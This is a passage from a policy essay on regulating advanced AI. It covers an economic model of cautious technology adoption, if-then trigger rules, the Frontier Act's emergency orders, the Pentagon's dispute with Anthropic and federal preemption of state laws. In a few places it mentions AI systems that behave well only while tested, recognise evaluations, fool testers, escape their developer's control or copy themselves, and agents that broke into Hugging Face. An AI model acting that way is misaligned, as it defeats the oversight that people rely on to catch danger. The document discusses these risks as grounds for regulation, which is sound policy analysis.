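The economist Joshua Gans gives similar advice in Project Syndicate, rejecting the choice between AI and no AI. He recommends small experiments that reveal harm while people can still limit it, and ways to make AI adoption more reversible. This approach should work well for harm that shows up on a small scale, such as a tutoring program that makes pupils worse at mathematics. It would work less well for an AI system that behaves safely during the experiment but not afterwards, a possibility Bengio and colleagues raise about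 safety tests.

### A mathematical case for going slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents a mathematical model of when an economy should adopt a promising but possibly dangerous technology. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have seriously harmful uses. If it does, the harm begins at an unknown date, an event termed a "disaster" in the model. Industries that have already switched may then be unable to switch back.

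Every year without a disaster is mild evidence that there will never be one. If the initial probability of a disaster is μ₀, and a disaster that is going to happen arrives at a rate of λ a year, the probability after *t* quiet years is

μ = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial probability of 20% and a rate of 5% a year, so a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and 3.3% after 40.

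An industry should switch once its yearly gain is larger than the loss it risks by switching. If the two technologies suit the industry equally well, this condition is

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

N and O are the yearly outputs of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. η is the chance of being unable to switch back, and ρ is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value future output than present output. After a disaster, the technology does yearly harm worth δ times its output.

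The expression in square brackets is the total loss to an industry that gets stuck: everything the old technology would have produced, plus any harm beyond the value of the new technology's output. For example, $100 a year that grows by 2% and is discounted at 4% is worth $100 ÷ 0.02, or $5,000, today.

Suppose the two technologies start out equally productive, but the old one grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. Suppose also that the harm would be twice the new technology's output, and that half of the industries that had switched to it would be stuck with it. The table shows the choice facing one industry for every $100 the old technology would produce that year.

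| | After 20 quiet years | After 40 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from the new technology | $12.75 | $27.12 |
| Yearly chance of a disaster that leaves the industry stuck | 0.21% | 0.08% |
| Loss if that happens | $13,054 | $14,080 |
| Expected yearly loss | $27.49 | $11.52 |

The industry should wait at year 20, because by switching then it would risk losing more than twice what it gained. By year 40 the gain has doubled and a disaster has become much less likely, so the industry should switch.

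When a technology improves faster, that can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the harm from misuse ranges from one to five times output, depending on the industry. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, about 78% of industries should be using it by year 40, according to their formula. If it improves by 3.8% a year, only about 30% should be, because misuse of a more capable technology does more damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one.

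These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If industries could always switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it became more productive. If the harm were smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement would be a reason to adopt it sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that faster adoption can be best if regulation or something else prevents misuse.

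The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Waiting is much less attractive if people learn mainly from using it, as they have with many of AI's failures. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate even if nobody buys it, so the model is of little use for judging a pause in development. It measures the losses from adopting AI slowly, but leaves out foreign rivals.

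The model also cannot describe the explosive growth that some forecasters expect, because it requires the discount rate to be higher than the new technology's growth rate. Its figures of 40 and 60 years are therefore not a timetable for AI. The model does show that the chance of irreversible harm gives society a reason to wait, even if society is indifferent to risk and expects to adopt the technology eventually.

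Companies have less reason to wait because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on using the technology could correct this if it varied by industry. If such a tax is impractical, temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous industries can still be better than no regulation. This supports strict early rules for particular uses more clearly than it supports a general pause.

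Gans (2024) also uses an economic model in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, but his favours remedies applied after harm, particularly liability. His result is more persuasive for harm a company can pay for than for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

### Writing rules for a system nobody has seen

Critics say that rules for AGI will fail because nobody knows how AGI will work. This is a serious objection to rules that set technical requirements. For example, the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill depends on a computing threshold, and models have already become more capable in ways that such thresholds don't measure.

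Bengio and colleagues would instead use if-then rules, which take effect when a model reaches a given level of ability. Strict requirements would apply automatically if progress was fast and relax if it slowed. For example, a rule that developers must prevent a model from copying itself onto outside computers would make sense however the model worked. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive could also support the same rule, since those who expect slow progress would think it placed little burden on developers.

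Someone still has to decide when a model has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If an expert evaluator with unusual access can't be sure, a regulator will struggle too. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, so the threshold needs to be well below the level at which disaster becomes possible.

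Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps, because an unclear result then delays the developer rather than endangering the public. But no company can prove that a general-purpose model will never do anything terrible, so if the government demanded that certainty, requiring a safety case would amount to a ban.

Early rules can also stay in force after they stop being useful, as older technology laws have. The Sanders-Casar pause is particularly vulnerable to this because Congress could prolong it for years by not funding the new department's staff. An expiry date would prevent that, but a rule that expired just before AGI arrived would be useless. If-then rules are better in this respect because they place little burden on anyone if their condition is never met.

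Dickens considers the opposite danger, that politicians will pass weak early rules and think they have done enough. He looked for evidence on whether small regulations lead to larger ones and found it inconclusive. He supports weak rules anyway, but would rather campaign for strong ones.

### Rivals abroad

A country that slows its own developers may let another country build AGI first. President Trump made this point at the United Nations in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Winter and Bullock argue more cautiously that restricting AI in democracies might not reduce the long-term chance of catastrophe, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research.

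This objection is strongest against a long pause by one country, and weaker against rules that delay developers by a few weeks or require them to protect their models against theft. Security matters because a lead helps little if a rival can steal it. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the weights. If they are right, an American company that hurried would help China too.

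Winning the race is also worth much less if the winner can't control what it builds. An uncontrollable American system would endanger Americans as surely as a Chinese one. People who want to race therefore need to believe that their own side will solve the technical problem of controlling AI in time, but Lifland and colleagues judge that companies are not on track to do so.

The best solution would be an agreement that each side could verify, and the Sanders-Casar bill would direct the government to seek one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said he favours trying to slow down on similar terms, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. But a promise to stop if everyone else does will not bind a company until someone can check that the others have stopped,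 which is hard because a model is only a file. A government that waited for a treaty before making any domestic rules might still be waiting when AGI arrived.

### The precautionary principle

The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might endanger the public until the activity's supporters prove it safe. Winter and Bullock call this bad policy because it ignores the harm that the prohibition may do. Every revolutionary technology carries some risk, so the rule would have blocked most of them. The European Union's version is more reasonable because it accounts for the drawbacks of both regulating and failing to regulate.

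Some scholars defend a strict approach only for extreme risks. They reason that human extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so restricting it could lead to an infinite loss too, and the argument no longer favours caution.

Finite numbers are more useful. Suppose AI would lead to treatments that saved 5 million lives a year. Delaying AI by a year would then result in 5 million more deaths. If the feared catastrophe would kill a billion people, the delay would have to reduce its probability by 0.5 percentage points to save as many lives on average. If it would kill all 8 billion people alive, about 0.06 percentage points would be enough, even without counting future generations.

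These thresholds are low, which is why people who take extinction seriously are willing to accept large sacrifices. But the calculation depends on how much the delay reduces the danger, as well as how severe the danger is. A year spent developing and testing better controls might reduce it considerably, but the delay might increase it if careful companies stopped while careless ones continued.

Bengio and colleagues claim that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. This is easy to accept for inspections, security and if-then rules, which would do little harm if AGI turns out to be decades away. It is much less obvious for a general pause, which would delay useful products immediately.

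## Preparing to regulate without doing so yet

A government that doesn't know which rules it will need can still hire the people who would write them, collect information from developers and pass laws that let it act later. Winter and Bullock call this strategy "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now while quickly becoming able to write and enforce good ones. They make four assumptions:

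- AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution might arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, how dangerous they will be or which policies would handle them best.
- A technology this powerful would have military uses, so governments will inevitably have to oversee it to some extent.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

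The strategy depends most on the fourth assumption, because a government that could hire experts and set up secure testing in a month would lose little by waiting. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models supports that assumption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) objects that the danger apparently surprised officials, who then had to improvise with legally doubtful powers. He takes no position on whether the order was wise.

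Winter and Bullock, who support this strategy, think governments should put an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital into preparing. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, a 5% chance of making the transition go better would justify this many times over. That is a poor way to set a budget, since almost any project has some small chance of helping. But the sums under discussion are modest. The Great American AI Act draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, $100 million a year, the same amount as the minimum training cost of a single model covered by California's SB 1047.

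### What governments would do now

Winter and Bullock would start with a federal reporting duty and public disclosure, followed by independent audits. When the Biden administration proposed its reporting rule, the companies it would have covered didn't object to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry.

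They would also protect employees who warn a federal agency about a serious danger, even if their company has broken no law. Railway workers already have this protection when they report hazardous conditions. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, has introduced a bill that would extend it to AI workers.

For testing, they want Congress to give the Center a permanent legal basis, more money and a wider role. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart. They also want governments to subsidise independent evaluators and share test results with close allies.

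Winter and Bullock consider expert staff the most important part of the plan. They would hire more experts than current laws require, so that a government had people ready if it suddenly needed to act. Since public salaries can't match private ones, they suggest a "reserve corps" of outside experts whom officials could call on in an emergency, and easier ways to borrow staff from companies. In the European Union, they would speed up hiring and resist pressure to share out jobs by nationality. Borrowed staff would bring a conflict of interest, because in an emergency the government might need an expert on loan from OpenAI to judge that company.

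Governments would also help developers secure their models. A company that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can hold the model back, but this achieves little if a foreign government has already stolen the weights. Winter and Bullock propose detailed voluntary security standards that draw on the government's long experience of protecting classified information.

Finally, they would let an agency define terms such as "frontier model", because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can. The EU AI Act is only partly flexible in this way, because it regulates models rather than companies, and an agency cannot change that. As a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has created a new one and taken on all the duties that follow.

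Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would have a negligible effect on innovation. This is convincing for a reporting duty that covers a handful of companies. They concede that audits are somewhat more burdensome, and that overly broad whistleblower laws could help employees leave with trade secrets. The claim is least convincing for security, where Dickens thinks rules strong enough to stop theft would have to be highly restrictive. Voluntary standards avoid most of the burden, but developers can ignore them.

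### What preparation is worth

A simple calculation shows why preparing can be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious danger, and regulation costs 10 arbitrary units whenever the government imposes it. If the rules are already in force when the danger appears, the remaining harm is 5. If the government has made no preparations, it acts too late to keep the harm below 60. Preparing costs 1 in advance and reduces the harm from 60 to 10.

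| | Cost in every case | Further cost if the danger is real | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate now | 10 | 5 | 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11 |
| Wait without preparing | 0 | 10 + 60 = 70 | 0.2 × 70 = 14 |
| Prepare, then regulate if necessary | 1 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 |

Preparing to regulate is the least expensive option because the government pays for full regulation only if it proves necessary, but still acts early enough to prevent most of the harm from AI.

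If the probability of danger is *p*, the expected loss is 10 + 5*p* from regulating now, 70*p* from waiting and 1 + 20*p* from preparing. Preparing therefore has the lowest expected loss over a wide range of probabilities, between 2% and 60%. Regulating now is better above that range, and doing nothing is better below it.

If the warning comes so late that even a prepared government suffers harm of *H*, the expected loss from preparing is 1 + 0.2 × (10 + *H*). This is more than 11 when *H* is above 40, so the government would then do better to regulate at the start.

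The government must also be willing to act on the warning. Suppose a prepared government acts in time with probability *q*, and otherwise suffers the same harm of 60 as an unprepared one. Preparing then costs

1 + 0.2 × [20*q* + 70(1 − *q*)] = 15 − 10*q*.

If *q*, the chance that politicians act on a warning, is below 40%, regulating now is cheaper. A country whose politicians seldom act on warnings therefore has a reason to adopt strict rules early, even if it will probably never need them.

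### How an if-then rule works

If-then rules can make action more likely by specifying in advance what will trigger it, but someone must also judge whether the condition holds. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes a detailed example in the Frontier Act, Obernolte and Trahan's bill.

1. **The condition.** A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that it will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model might do this by helping someone build a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.
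2. **The judge.** A private verification organisation, licensed by the government and hired by the developer, assesses the developer's safety measures continuously. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
3. **The consequence.** The secretary may suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
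4. **The appeal.** The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

Suppose a verifier finds that an unreleased model can guide a biology student through making a virus more contagious. The verifier tells the secretary within three days, and the secretary blocks the release but lets the company's safety staff keep working on the model. The developer then trains the model to refuse such requests. If new tests show that the model reliably refuses and meets the conditions in the order, the secretary must lift the order. If they don't, a provisional order followed by a final one could block the release for 135 days before the secretary needed to make a new finding.

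The developer could argue, for example, that the risk is not imminent while the model remains on the developer's own computers, or that the model only repeats publicly available information, which the bill excludes. The verifier might also miss the danger, because it depends on the developer's fees and because, as Dickens points out, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only during tests would never trigger the rule.

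Some dangerous models would also fall outside the rule. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and only developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would need a verifier. Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them if dangerous abilities became cheaper to develop.

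### Would anyone act?

Under the bill, the secretary "may" act but doesn't have to, even if the verifier finds the danger and everyone accepts its finding. Winter and Bullock admit that people might disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. They mention if-then rules as one option but don't propose a specific trigger.

Dickens doubts that a clear warning will come, because an AI system capable of killing everyone would also be clever enough to fool its testers. If he is right, *H* in the calculation is very large and preparation won't be enough. But some dangers have come with a warning. Anthropic recognised Mythos Preview's hacking ability before announcing the model, and OpenAI's agents did limited damage when they broke into Hugging Face.

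The government's response to these warnings suggests that an American government may overreact to a small danger and fail to act on a larger one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two models offline over what it later called a narrow jailbreak. After the more serious Hugging Face break-in in July, Congress debated several bills but passed none.

A stronger if-then rule would make the suspension automatic unless the secretary cancelled it in writing within a few days. Officials would then have to take responsibility for letting a dangerous model continue. But a mistaken verifier could stop a harmless model, so the rule would need a very quick appeal.

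### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

People who distrust the government worry more about officials who are too eager to act. Winter and Bullock compare the risk to giving regulators a hammer and seeing them find nails everywhere. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows that the worry is reasonable.

According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a national security risk to the military's supply chain in March. He also ordered military contractors to stop doing business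 with it, and President Trump banned its products across the government. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts disagreed about them. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin ruled the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

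On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found no retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that overly restricted AI models might shut down during important military operations. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

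Before these rulings, Winter and Bullock wrote that the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They also recognized that in a real emergency, a government might need to take the same steps, such as removing a company from military supply chains or forcing it to change a model. They therefore didn't recommend expanding emergency powers. They suggested allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, with standard tests to check for this. That would make it harder to use AI against citizens, but it wouldn't stop an official from punishing an AI company.

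Their main reply is that the measures they do recommend, such as reporting duties, testing and hiring, give officials little power to abuse. Clark, in *Import AI 456*, supports all the recommendations but questions this reply. He warns that a motivated government can use an authority far more forcefully than its drafters intended, which he has seen from the company's side as a co-founder of Anthropic. For example, an agency could use a reporting duty to overwhelm a company it disliked with demands for documents.

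But the Pentagon didn't need a new AI law to blacklist Anthropic. Keeping the government ignorant about AI would not have prevented the dispute, and might make the next one worse if officials can't tell a real danger from an imagined one. The dispute is a better argument for limiting the government's power to punish or stop a company. The Frontier Act's emergency orders would pose a greater risk of abuse than a reporting duty, but the government would at least have to state its grounds, and the orders would expire. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

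### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Flexible rules also move decisions from elected legislators to officials. Voters can see how their senator voted on a statute, but few will notice when an agency changes a definition. An agency can act faster still by skipping the usual public comment period, but outsiders then lose their chance to object. The Supreme Court has recently limited how much of this power Congress can hand over to agencies.

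Winter and Bullock would limit the subjects an agency can make rules on, and have Congress and the White House watch it closely. They add that an unprepared government might behave much less democratically. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has predicted that national security fears will lead the United States to take over AI development in a huge government project, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. A government with good information and milder powers would have alternatives to a takeover.

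This is a good reply for technical matters, such as how to measure a model's abilities, but it is less persuasive when officials have to decide how much danger the public should accept. Under the Frontier Act, a verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. An expert can estimate how likely a model is to help a terrorist, but whether faster drug research is worth that risk is a political question, and the bill would leave much of that decision to a private company. Congress could instead set the maximum level of risk itself and let experts decide how to measure it.

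### Do weak rules lead to stronger ones?

Campaigners for strict regulation have to decide whether preparation will help their cause or delay it. Dickens expects weak rules to do little directly to prevent human extinction, and values them mainly because they might make stronger ones possible. Officials who monitor developers will know which companies a stronger law needs to cover, and published tests and whistleblowers may reveal something alarming enough to make politicians act.

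Weak rules could satisfy politicians, and campaigning for them also leaves less time to campaign for strong ones. Dickens thinks this second drawback is sometimes negligible. For example, a safety group that issued a statement supporting SB 53 wasn't taking attention away from a stronger bill, because there was no competing bill.

The most rigorous evidence he found was a 1983 review of psychological research on the foot-in-the-door effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed and sometimes showed the opposite effect, and experiments on individuals are a poor guide to how legislatures behave.

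Recent AI laws are more relevant, but they also provide mixed evidence. Illinois built on California's disclosure law, SB 53, by adding compulsory audits. Bullock notes that the Great American AI Act draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53, then added licensed auditors and federal power to set minimum standards. But Trahan said the announcement of Mythos Preview's abilities had motivated her to support the bill, so Congress might have taken up the subject without SB 53.

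An ambitious law can provoke enough opposition that little of it survives. Colorado weakened its 2024 AI Act after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

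On balance, Dickens's position seems right. Weak rules are worth having, particularly if they produce information or expertise that a stronger law could use. They are most likely to hinder stronger regulation if they come with a ban on it, which is the main danger in the preemption debate.

### Preemption of state laws

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In June 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing nearly all laws specifically about AI. A later version cut this to five years and applied only to states that accepted certain federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a larger bill.

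Winter and Bullock agree that the federal government should eventually take the lead on frontier AI, since one set of rules is better than fifty. They opposed the moratorium because it would have displaced state laws without putting a federal standard in their place. Congress struggles to pass laws, with only 27 bills enacted in 2023, so it might never have supplied that standard or repealed the moratorium. They say Congress had never before displaced nearly all state laws on a new technology without first deciding how to regulate it. They think Congress should settle on a federal rule for a particular subject before preempting state rules on it.

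After the Senate vote, the Trump administration tried to limit state laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

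EPIC's president, Alan Butler, argues that the administration has no power to cancel state laws. None of these measures is a statute, and SB 53 remains in force. But a threatened lawsuit or loss of funding can influence a legislature.

Proposals in Congress have become narrower since 2025:

| | State laws it would displace | Federal rules on AI developers in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, June 2025 | Nearly all laws specifically about AI, for ten years (later five) | None |
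| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Disclosure, incident reports and licensed auditors |
| Frontier Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Rules on the same subjects, plus emergency orders |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | The federal rules become a minimum |

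Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. Courts often judge a state law by its effect rather than its wording. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because in effect it regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might count as regulating AI development if companies could comply only by retraining their models. The draft would also have blocked laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when the risks may be greater and harder to deny.

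The Frontier Act avoids much of this problem by preempting state rules only on subjects it regulates itself. It also preserves laws that protect minors and rules for businesses that use AI. But it would stop states from going further on catastrophic risk if the federal rules proved too weak.

Trahan's revision would remove that limit. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, a state could still require a report within 72 hours. States could keep experimenting, but companies would lose much of the uniformity they want because they would have to satisfy the strictest state. Somebody would also have to decide which law was "more protective", which is easy when comparing deadlines but hard when comparing different kinds of audit.

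Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves the revision's chances there. It would still have to pass the Senate, and President Trump has asked for a single national standard that burdens companies as little as possible.
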